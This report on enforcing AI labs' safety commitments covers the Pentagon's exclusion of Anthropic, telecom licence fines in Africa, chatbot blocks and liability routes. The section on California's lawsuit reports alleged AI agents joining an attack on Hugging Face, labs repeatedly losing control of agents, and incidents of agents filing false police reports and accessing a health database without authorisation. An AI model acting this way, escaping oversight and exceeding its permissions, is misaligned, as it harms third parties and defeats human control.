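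In their foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that excluding Chinese models early would be cheaper than removing them after they have spread.

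The report says a ban would be hard to enforce because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. It therefore also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. The list would help with honest suppliers, but an official who suspected a false list would need an expert to trace a renamed model to its source.

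The proposal would exclude models because of where their developers are based. This may be reasonable if the worry is Chinese government influence, which a company cannot rule out by making a promise. But the ban would give Chinese developers no reason to keep their safety commitments. Zhipu, for example, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and the ban would apply to it whether or not it kept them. In the deterrence condition, p and q would both be close to 1, so the gap between them would be close to zero.

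### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance.

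On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

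Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A supply chain law for federal agencies, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
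| Whose sabotage or interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason the court found for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Inadequate | Fair |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, of the Northern District of California, found that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation" for speech. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. The department justified its actions in a four-page memorandum written after the public announcements. In it, the department warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might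 tamper with a future version.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would do what it needed. Anthropic acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Lin had given these episodes much less weight. The refusals she examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the military operation.

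On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

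### Did the exclusion punish a safety limit?

The exclusion in effect largely punished Anthropic for keeping its two limits. Even the D.C. Circuit, which sided with the government, held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that would have meant giving up those limits. On Lin's account, Anthropic's offence was defending the limits in public, and the government might have made a quiet deal with it afterwards. Either way, other labs would learn that they can lose government business by holding to a safety limit.

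This case supports only limited conclusions, partly because the restrictions were terms of use and not among the promises that Anthropic made in Washington or Seoul. An army that declines to buy a model because of its restrictions is also making an ordinary purchasing decision, and Lin accepted that the department could pick another supplier. Ordering unrelated agencies and private contractors to drop the supplier too goes much further. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

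If a buyer excludes companies that keep a voluntary safety limit and rewards those that drop it, q is larger than p in the deterrence condition. The gap p − q is then negative, so a larger penalty gives companies more reason to abandon the limit.

The best protection is to separate the buyer from the body that judges safety. WHO does not use the medicines it lists, so it gains nothing by approving or rejecting a particular manufacturer. A defence ministry that wants fewer restrictions on a model is badly placed to decide whether its developer is trustworthy. Exclusion rules should also state the grounds in advance, let the company respond before the ban begins, and limit the ban to the contracts where the problem arises. The law in the D.C. Circuit case already requires written findings that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but a judge may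 be reluctant to question those findings when the government invokes national security. The D.C. Circuit had earlier refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

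The dispute also shows how hard it is for a government to give up a model it needs. Trump gave the department up to six months to phase out Claude. In April, after Lin temporarily blocked the ban, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

### Small buyers and joint purchasing

Most governments lack the leverage that the Pentagon had over Anthropic. The Pentagon could threaten the company with the loss of large contracts and, through the Pentagon's contractors, many private customers. Anthropic estimated that full exclusion could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

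Even a regulator that catches most breaches and makes few mistakes needs a penalty of about $267 million to deter the invented company from skipping its tests. If a small state spends $5 million a year on the company's models, a three-year exclusion would cost the company at most $15 million. Eighteen such states would have to act together to reach the necessary penalty, or 36 if only half of the lost revenue would have been profit.

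Small buyers of medicines have the same problem. Several people whom Nebot Giralt and colleagues interviewed said that suppliers were less likely to accept or prioritise small orders, and that prices were harder to negotiate. Since the late 1970s, countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have dealt with this by pooling their vaccine orders through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization. This lets a small island buy vaccines on the same terms as a much larger country.

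Governments could buy AI services through a similar fund, with a single set of safety conditions and one small team to check them, so that each member would not have to hire its own specialists. But a lab facing exclusion could offer one government a large discount to buy separately, and every member that accepted would weaken the penalty. To prevent this, members would have to commit their budgets in advance and agree that a majority, or an independent body, could suspend a supplier for all of them.

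Donors may be easier to organise than dozens of ministries. Prequalification became powerful because a few large funders of health programmes made it a condition of funding. Development banks and aid agencies that pay for government computer systems could likewise require that any AI model in them come from a developer that has completed an external audit. A poor country would then benefit from the rule without having to threaten a frontier lab by itself.

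## Licence conditions and control of market access

A small state may buy almost nothing from a frontier lab, but it can still decide whether the lab may do business there. Governments use this power in many industries through licences. A phone company needs a licence to use the airwaves, a drug importer needs one to sell tablets, and either can lose it by breaking its conditions.

### How a licence turns a promise into a duty

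Suppose a phone company announces that it will drop no more than 2% of calls, then drops 5%. A regulator that wants to punish it must first find a law that covers broken announcements. If the 2% limit is a condition of the company's licence, exceeding it is a breach, and the regulator need not show that anyone relied on the promise or suffered harm. A licence can also require the company to hand over records and admit inspectors, which makes it easier to check whether the company skipped a process.

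The regulator also has more than one penalty to choose from. Robinson and Okeleke (2020), in *Modernising quality of service regulations in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a report for the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, describe the sanctions that telecom regulators use. From mild to severe, the main ones run roughly as follows:

1. Publish the failure.
2. Demand a plan to fix it.
3. Fine the operator.
4. Stop it from advertising or signing up new customers.
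5. Suspend or revoke its licence.

A government will hesitate to suspend a phone network that millions of people use, but a ban on signing up new customers costs the company money without cutting off existing ones. The equivalent for an AI company would be a ban on new customers or new models while its current services keep running.

### Fines for poor phone service

African telecom regulators have used fines heavily. Using public data, Robinson and Okeleke count more than $50 million in fines on operators in sub-Saharan Africa during the 2010s. The count comes from an organisation that represents the fined companies and argues against financial penalties.

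In 2018 Ghana's regulator gave four operators three months to fix their networks, then fined all of them when they fell short. The GSMA report gives the total as $5.92 million in one place and $7 million in another. One operator's fine of $1.58 million equalled 0.3% of its service revenue that year, or 1.1% of its capital spending. If meeting the standard would have cost more than that, paying the fine was cheaper.

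Some regulators had to fine operators repeatedly. Niger fined four operators in October 2017 and four in December 2019, when the fines were between 1% and 1.5% of annual turnover. Tanzania fined six in April 2017 and six in December 2019. The fines did not bring every operator up to the standard, though service might have been worse without them.

The trade body argues that fines take money away from network investment, but its own figures make this hard to believe for the region as a whole. Operators there invested nearly $70 billion in their networks over the decade, and $50 million in fines is about 0.07% of that.

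Its complaint about fairness is stronger. One leading West African operator attributed up to 70% of its quality problems to causes outside its control, and the report's examples of such causes include power cuts and vandalism. Some regulators also measure the same failure twice, once as dropped calls and again as calls retained, so one fault can bring two penalties. Operators and regulators also disagree about how to run a "drive test", in which testers make calls from a moving vehicle, including whether the second phone should move too and how close to a mast the test should be.

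A regulator that cannot tell whether poor service comes from bad management or a cut cable will fine some operators that ran their networks properly, which raises q, the chance of a wrongful sanction. Ghana has tried two remedies, according to News Ghana's *Ghana’s Networks Face Fines After Call Drop Rules Tighten*. The regulator signalled that it would no longer accept cut cables and unstable power as routine excuses, and it began to replace the operators' monthly reports with its own real-time monitoring. Independent monitoring should help more, because refusing excuses also makes unfair fines more likely.

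### MTN and the 5.1 million SIM cards

The Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) ordered operators to disconnect SIM cards whose owners had not registered. Many such cards ended up with militant groups like Boko Haram, according to DW's *Nigerian executive steps down over fine* (2015). MTN, a South African company with about 60 million Nigerian subscribers, missed the deadline for 5.1 million cards and received Nigeria's largest telecom fine.

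The commission announced a fine of $5.2 billion on 26 October 2015, according to ISS Today's *Can diplomacy save MTN in Nigeria?* (2015). That was about $1,000 per card, and MTN's chief operating officer later complained that many of these customers did not bring in that much in a year. MTN's shares fell by at least 17%. Its chief executive, Sifiso Dabengwa, resigned two weeks after the announcement.

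During the negotiations that followed, the fine dropped to $3.4 billion and then rose to $3.9 billion, according to Tredger (2016) in *MTN Nigeria settles fine*. MTN paid 50 billion naira in February 2016 as a gesture of good faith. In March, Bloomberg reported that the company had offered 300 billion naira to settle, although TechCentral's *MTN said to make progress on fine settlement* (2016) noted that MTN told shareholders to treat the report with caution. The two sides settled in June for 330 billion naira, 32% of the original fine.

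The settlement was worth about $1.67 billion at the official exchange rate, but TechCentral calculated that it was worth only a little over half that at the parallel market rate. MTN could pay in instalments until May 2019, and IT Pulse quotes the company as saying it paid in full and on time.

MTN also agreed to list its Nigerian business on the local stock exchange and to follow the telecom industry's corporate governance code, which was not yet mandatory. Nigeria thus used a penalty for one breach to obtain a voluntary commitment on another subject.

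The breach was very easy to prove, because the NCC could count the unregistered cards still working after the deadline and did not have to judge MTN's engineering. But this evidence did not settle the size of the penalty, which had grown with the number of cards until it was too large to collect easily. MTN had a reason to compromise because Nigeria was its largest market, and the government had one because it could hardly shut down a network with 60 million subscribers.

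Some observers thought the government mainly wanted the money. Dianna Games, who headed the South Africa-Nigeria Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that the fine would raise a lot of revenue. That suspicion matters even when a breach is real, because a government that comes to rely on fines has a reason to allege breaches that never happened.

A fine can hurt a company even when the government fails to collect most of it. Even after the reduction, MTN paid roughly thirty times the service-quality fines that GSMA counted for the whole region over a decade. Its shares rose 18% on news of the settlement but were still down 22% since the fine, according to The News Nigeria's *MTN to pay N330b to Nigeria as final ‘fine’ settlement* (2016).

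An AI regulator that fined a company a fixed amount per affected user could reach an equally unrealistic total. It could avoid some of the bargaining by capping the fine in advance at a share of the company's local revenue that exceeds what the company would gain from the breach.

### Nigeria's site audit

The NCC's recent enforcement has relied more on inspections. It issued stricter service rules in July 2024 and set a compliance deadline of September 2025. TechCabal's *Nigeria’s telecom regulator moves to impose $8.85m fines over poor service* reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the commission audited 965 mast sites in the Federal Capital Territory, about 65% of the total there. It examined power systems, cooling and security, and found 5,557 faults, or nearly six per site. Companies had fixed 81% of them by 31 December.

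That is a quick response, and the method suits a regulator with few specialists because it takes much less skill to see that a cooling unit is broken than to work out why calls are dropping. But the figures are the regulator's own and cover only the territory around the capital. There was also no comparison group of similar, unaudited sites, so it is impossible to know how many faults the companies would have fixed anyway.

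The commission's existing fines posed little threat to the companies. In October 2025 it fined the operators Globacom and Airtel and the tower company IHS a combined 45 million naira (about $32,100), an average of 15 million each, which the law firm Templars gives as the maximum fine under the updated rules. The larger threat was pending penalties totalling about 12.4 billion naira ($8.85 million), for which the commission had already sent notices.

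Even that sum was only about 0.5% of the roughly 2.5 trillion naira that operators and tower companies invested in 2025, according to figures in *NCC Reads Riot Act to Telecom Giants* (Oluka, 2026). The companies could also afford more repairs than before. The commission had approved changes to their tariffs in January 2025 because of rising costs, and it credits this decision with more than $1 billion of new investment.

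Phone service has improved modestly. Oluka reports that the national median download speed rose from 16.5 to 20 megabits per second between January 2024 and May 2026, though most of that period came before the commission began enforcing the new rules in November 2025. Tower sites had power 99.7% of the time, up from 99.3% in January 2025. At those rates, the average site would be without power for about 26 hours a year, down from 61.

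Customers are still unhappy. Nnamani (2026), in *NCC vows to sanction telcos over poor service quality*, reported in October that the commission was again threatening operators with sanctions. The next month, the Senate opened an inquiry into dropped calls and unexplained charges. Okogba (2026), in *Senate’s latest summons of telcos*, counted it as at least the fifth major parliamentary intervention on the subject. A House committee had summoned the operators' chief executives in October, but they did not turn up, and the committee warned that it might have them arrested.

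The commission has meanwhile changed what happens to the money from fines. In March it announced that operators must compensate phone users for poor service (NCC, 2026), and about 75 million users had received compensation by September, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Tower companies must invest their fines in their own infrastructure, with measurable results. Chad agreed a similar arrangement with its two operators in 2019.

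Letting companies spend their fines on equipment addresses the industry's complaint about lost investment, but it weakens the penalty because a company can spend its fine on batteries it was going to buy anyway. A regulator that let a frontier lab spend its fine on safety testing would face the same problem, and would find it harder to check how much the lab had already planned to spend.

### Medicines and the limits of a licence

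Medicines regulators decide which products companies may sell and which they may import. Nigeria used both powers aggressively in the 2000s. Dora Akunyili took charge of the national drug regulator, NAFDAC, in 2001. Under her, the agency blacklisted foreign manufacturers, many of them in India and China, restricted drug imports to a few ports and airports, and closed open-air markets known for selling fake drugs. NAFDAC said the share of fake drugs fell from about 41% in 2001 to about 17% in 2006.

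It is hard to know how much of that fall was real, because the agency was reporting on its own success and surveys of medicines give very different results depending on which drugs and shops they sample. In WHO's 2011 antimalarial survey, about 64% of the Nigerian samples failed, the worst result of the six countries. A failed sample is not always a fake, since a genuine tablet may contain too little of the drug or spoil in the heat. Akunyili's bans could therefore have removed many fakes and still left patients with a lot of bad medicine.

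Chabalenge, Sahota and colleagues (2025), in *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa*, conclude that such medicines do not appear to have declined over 20 years, despite several efforts to reduce them. They attribute this partly to low penalties. In Tanzania, the penalty for dealing in bad medicines was less than $2,000 and two years in prison. In Nigeria, it was 500,000 naira (about $1,200 in 2021) and up to 15 years in prison.

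A trafficker could treat a $1,200 fine as a business expense, and inflation reduces the real value of a fixed fine every year. The same 500,000 naira would be worth about $360 at the exchange rate TechCabal used. Nigeria's maximum prison sentence is long, at 15 years, but it will have little effect on the expected penalty if judges can impose the fine instead or if the police seldom catch anyone. Raising the fine would help only with the problem of judges imposing it instead of prison.

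A licence also doesn't bind sellers who never apply for one. Approval of a new medicine in Africa can take up to seven years, and Chabalenge and colleagues argue that such delays discourage reputable suppliers. Many patients then buy elsewhere. In one study of northern Cameroon, 87% of people had bought medicines from unregulated vendors, who were cheaper and more convenient. A country that made AI companies wait years for permission could similarly push people towards models they can download and run without approval.

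### What could serve as a licence for AI

Most countries have no AI licence to suspend, though politicians and companies have proposed one. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a company's licence if it broke safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing body that September, but Congress did not adopt it.

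Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In March 2024, India's technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models. It dropped the requirement within about two weeks, after protests from start-ups and investors.

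One objection to licensing is that small competitors cannot handle the paperwork that large labs can. Another is that regulators without experts might approve every application because they could not judge any of them, and the approval would then look like an official guarantee of safety. A modest licence would avoid some of these problems. It could require the largest developers to register, name a local representative and file an external auditor's report each year, but it would not certify that their models were safe.

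Governments that do not want a new licence could attach conditions to permissions that already exist.

**Data centres.** A lab that wants to build a data centre needs land, a grid connection and often water. A government could make these conditional on whoever trains models there keeping their safety commitments. Its bargaining power is greatest before construction, because afterwards it will not want to lose the jobs and taxes. The data centre often belongs to a cloud company rather than the lab, so the permit would have to require the owner to cut off a customer that missed, say, an audit deadline. Nigeria's telecom rules already cover the companies that own the masts as well as the operators that use them.

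An inspector can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but can't tell from this whether the lab tested its model properly. Few governments outside the United States and China have a large AI data centre that they could threaten with sanctions.

Nearly every country licenses its banks and phone companies, which increasingly use AI. A central bank could require banks to use only models whose developers have published an external audit. It could enforce this without pursuing a developer in California, because it already inspects the banks and can fine them.

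The European Union has a version of this power. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, lets supervisors examine technology suppliers that are critical to the financial system. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of such a supplier until it deals with the risks. The law concerns financial stability, so it would not cover a lab that broke a promise about biological weapons, but a government could write a similar rule that did.

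A ban would harm banks when a lab breaks its promise, because they would have to replace a model that may be built into their fraud checks or customer service. Giving banks six months to switch would reduce the harm, and applying the ban only to new contracts would reduce it further.

A government can also order internet providers to block a service, or order the company to stop serving local users. This requires no technical knowledge of the model, and three countries have tried it on well-known chatbots.

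### Three temporary blocks

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in Indonesia | Grok in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users lost access | 31 March 2023 | 10 January 2026 | 11 January 2026 |
| Government allowed or announced its return | 28 April 2023 | 1 February 2026 | 23 January 2026 |
| Main concern | Personal data and children's access | Sexual images of people who had not consented | Sexual images of people who had not consented |
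| Basis for restoring access | Changes to the service, from a published list | A written plan from the company | The company's confirmation that safeguards were in place |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited a data leak earlier that month and objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by shutting off ChatGPT for users in Italy.

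In April the authority published the terms for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a proper age-verification system. OpenAI made enough of these changes for the service to return after four weeks.

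An official could check most of the terms by visiting the website. For the hardest one, the authority wanted OpenAI to correct false statements about real people on request. The company said this was not technically possible and offered to delete the information instead.

The block also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days. It then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to bypass censorship. A block may therefore become much less effective once users have had time to find ways around it.

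People were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X, Musk's social media company, on 3 January 2026 and to xAI on 8 January (Yusof, 2026, *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*). Indonesia was the first to block the chatbot, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both governments considered the existing safeguards inadequate (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Malaysia said the block would remain until effective ones were in place.

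X announced new restrictions on 14 January. Malaysian officials met the company a week later and lifted the block on 23 January. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X "has confirmed" the required measures, and mentions no independent test. The regulator promised to keep monitoring the service.

The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Indonesia suspended Grok for three weeks. In lifting the ban, the communications ministry relied on a letter in which X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and a process for handling incidents. According to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the ministry said it would continually verify these measures and could block Grok again if X broke its commitments.

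The safeguards did not fully work. A think tank's mid-January analysis found that most of the content users generated still showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). When nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters after the curbs, it sometimes made sexualized images even when they told it that the people shown did not consent (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). However, Grok's public account on X no longer produced the same flood of images (Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*).

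These tests may not reflect what users in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could do, because X had said it would apply extra limits where such images were illegal. It is also unclear how much the two blocks contributed to the changes, because Grok had restricted image generation to paying users before either block began. Britain had also opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying global revenue, and the European Union, India and France were scrutinising the chatbot.

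The three governments acted under laws on personal data or harmful content, not to enforce a voluntary safety commitment. xAI's promises in Seoul concerned much more severe risks. But the letter X sent to Indonesia comes close to a licence condition, because the company promised specific improvements and the government said what it would do if those improvements failed. X was already on Indonesia's register of electronic services, so the ministry has a continuing relationship with it. In 2022 Indonesia temporarily blocked several services, including PayPal and the games shop Steam, for missing the deadline to register.

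Indonesia and Malaysia had no public test for deciding when to restore access. They could have written a hundred requests for forbidden images, run them from local accounts, and lifted the block only once Grok refused nearly all of them, then repeated the test every month with new requests. Ordinary officials can recognise a sexual image, so this would have required patience more than expertise. If the promise concerned help with a biological weapon, the same officials could not write the requests safely or judge the answers, and they would have to rely on a foreign institute's tests before blocking or restoring access.

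## Liability triggers

A government that cannot judge whether an AI company has kept a safety promise can let others take the company to court for breaking it. Victims, investors or a public prosecutor gather the evidence, both sides hire experts, and a judge or jury decides. The government provides the courts and the law that makes companies liable for broken promises.

The table describes five such rules, mainly as they work or would work in American law, since most frontier labs are American.

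| Route | Who sues | What they must prove | Technical knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive-practice law | A consumer agency or attorney general, sometimes customers | The company made a claim that was likely to mislead people about something important to them | Little, if the company's records contradict the claim |
| Investor law | Shareholders or a securities regulator | A false statement that mattered to investors; shareholders must also show a loss | Little about AI, but a lot about share prices |
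| Negligence | People the company harmed | The company was careless, and this caused the harm | A lot |
| A law on safety frameworks | An attorney general or regulator | The company did not follow its own published framework | Depends on how exact the framework is |
| Loss of a safe harbour | People the company harmed | The company had no valid certificate, and was negligent | None for the certificate, a lot for the negligence |

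### Deceptive claims about safety

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. It also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, which helps an agency with few experts. If a lab advertises that it tests every model for biological risks, the agency can ask for the test results the lab had when it made the claim.

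However, a broken promise is not always deceptive. A claim about current practice, such as "We monitor all our tests", can be false when a company makes it, but a promise about future conduct, such as "We will pause if our models become too dangerous", is deceptive only if the company never meant it or keeps advertising it after dropping it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments openly, so a deception case over them would be difficult. Courts also tend to dismiss vague statements, such as "we take safety seriously", as sales talk.

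The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that forbids the conduct and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises. The order turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but Facebook faced no serious penalty until 2019, when it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

The agency is now examining AI companies' claims. It began its inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand for documents that ran to more than 50 pages. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy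 policies. Its lawyers can use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

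Answering such demands burdens a company whether or not it broke a promise. If honest and dishonest labs are equally likely to receive one, that burden does not deter breaches. The agency's independence is also in question. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, and the same administration tried to exclude Anthropic from government work for keeping two safety limits.

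### California's case against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the general public. The case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

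California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state also says the company broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

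Much of the deception claim requires little knowledge of machine learning, since the state can compare OpenAI's assurances of constant oversight with the number of days the company took to notice the attack. Getting records has been the bigger obstacle. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The nuisance claim will probably need more expert evidence, because the state has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public.

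The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows the state up to $2,500 for each one. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading messages to customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

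Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but only if they have lost money or property themselves, and they cannot collect civil penalties. In November, four non-profits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

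Companies can also face lawsuits for making a safety promise. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users from two states are suing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX under competition law because the labs announced that they would "pace the frontier", or slow down development together. If such suits succeed, labs will have a reason to avoid joint promises, including those that would make everyone safer. A government that wants labs to make joint safety promises should therefore say which ones competition law allows.

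### Statements to investors

Shareholders who sue a public company for fraud in the United States must ordinarily prove that it knowingly or recklessly made an important false statement, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Companies have some protection for predictions that come with proper warnings.

The rules are stricter for a company's first public sale of shares. Buyers can sue over an important false statement in the document the company files before the sale, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The protection for predictions does not apply either. A lab that exaggerated its safety controls in that document would face more legal risk than one that exaggerated them in a blog post.

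However, investor law compensates shareholders for their own losses. Under the rule for new offerings, damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price. Anthropic's shares were well above their offer price in early December, so an investor who sued then would have had no damages to claim, even if the filing had contained a false statement. If a lab made more money by skipping a safety test, its shareholders might have no loss.

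A mining disaster in Brazil shows that US investor law can help punish a lie about safety in a middle-income country, but that the penalties can be small compared with the harm. A dam owned by the company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later accused Vale of obtaining false safety certificates for its dams while assuring investors that they were stable. Vale settled with the SEC for $55.9 million in 2023, less than a hundredth of the roughly $7 billion it had agreed to pay in a 2021 settlement with Brazilian authorities.

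### Promises as evidence of reasonable care

People harmed by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence. They have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges have difficulty deciding what reasonable care means for a technology this new, so a published promise can help. If a developer promised to have outsiders red-team every model and then skipped this step, the victim's lawyer can present the promise as the developer's own view of what was necessary.

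A promise many companies have made could also be used against a company that never made it. Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to set risk thresholds in advance, so a victim could argue that any careful developer would do the same.

American courts generally accept a company's own rules as evidence but do not treat them as decisive. Otherwise a company that set itself a high standard and narrowly missed it could be worse off than one that promised nothing. The victim must also prove that keeping the promise would have prevented the harm. Both sides usually need experts on this question, and few victims could afford their own unless a lawyer worked for a share of the damages.

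### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. The two American laws penalise a company for departing from its own published framework, even without proof that anyone was misled or hurt.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
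| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of models that pose systemic risks |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on models, report incidents within 72 hours | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, protect the models, report serious incidents |
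| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission |

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) concerns catastrophic risks, such as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a banned false statement or failing to follow its own framework.

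Lawmakers weakened the bill before they passed it. Another analysis by the California Legislature lists the changes, which include a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and an exemption for false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects companies from punishment for honest mistakes, but the state may need an expert to say whether a statement was reasonable.

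New York made similar cuts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act lowers the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act also drops the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. But large developers will pay assessments to fund oversight. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the new office administering the act can also write detailed rules. New York could use these powers to build its technical capacity at the companies' expense.

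The American penalties are far smaller than what a lab could gain from a breach. The invented company that gains $200 million by skipping its tests would need to expect at least 200 fines of $1 million before it lost money. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. For the regulator that catches most breaches and makes few mistakes, the necessary penalty was $267 million, or 3% of a turnover of $8.9 billion, so the EU fine could deter a company of that size or larger.

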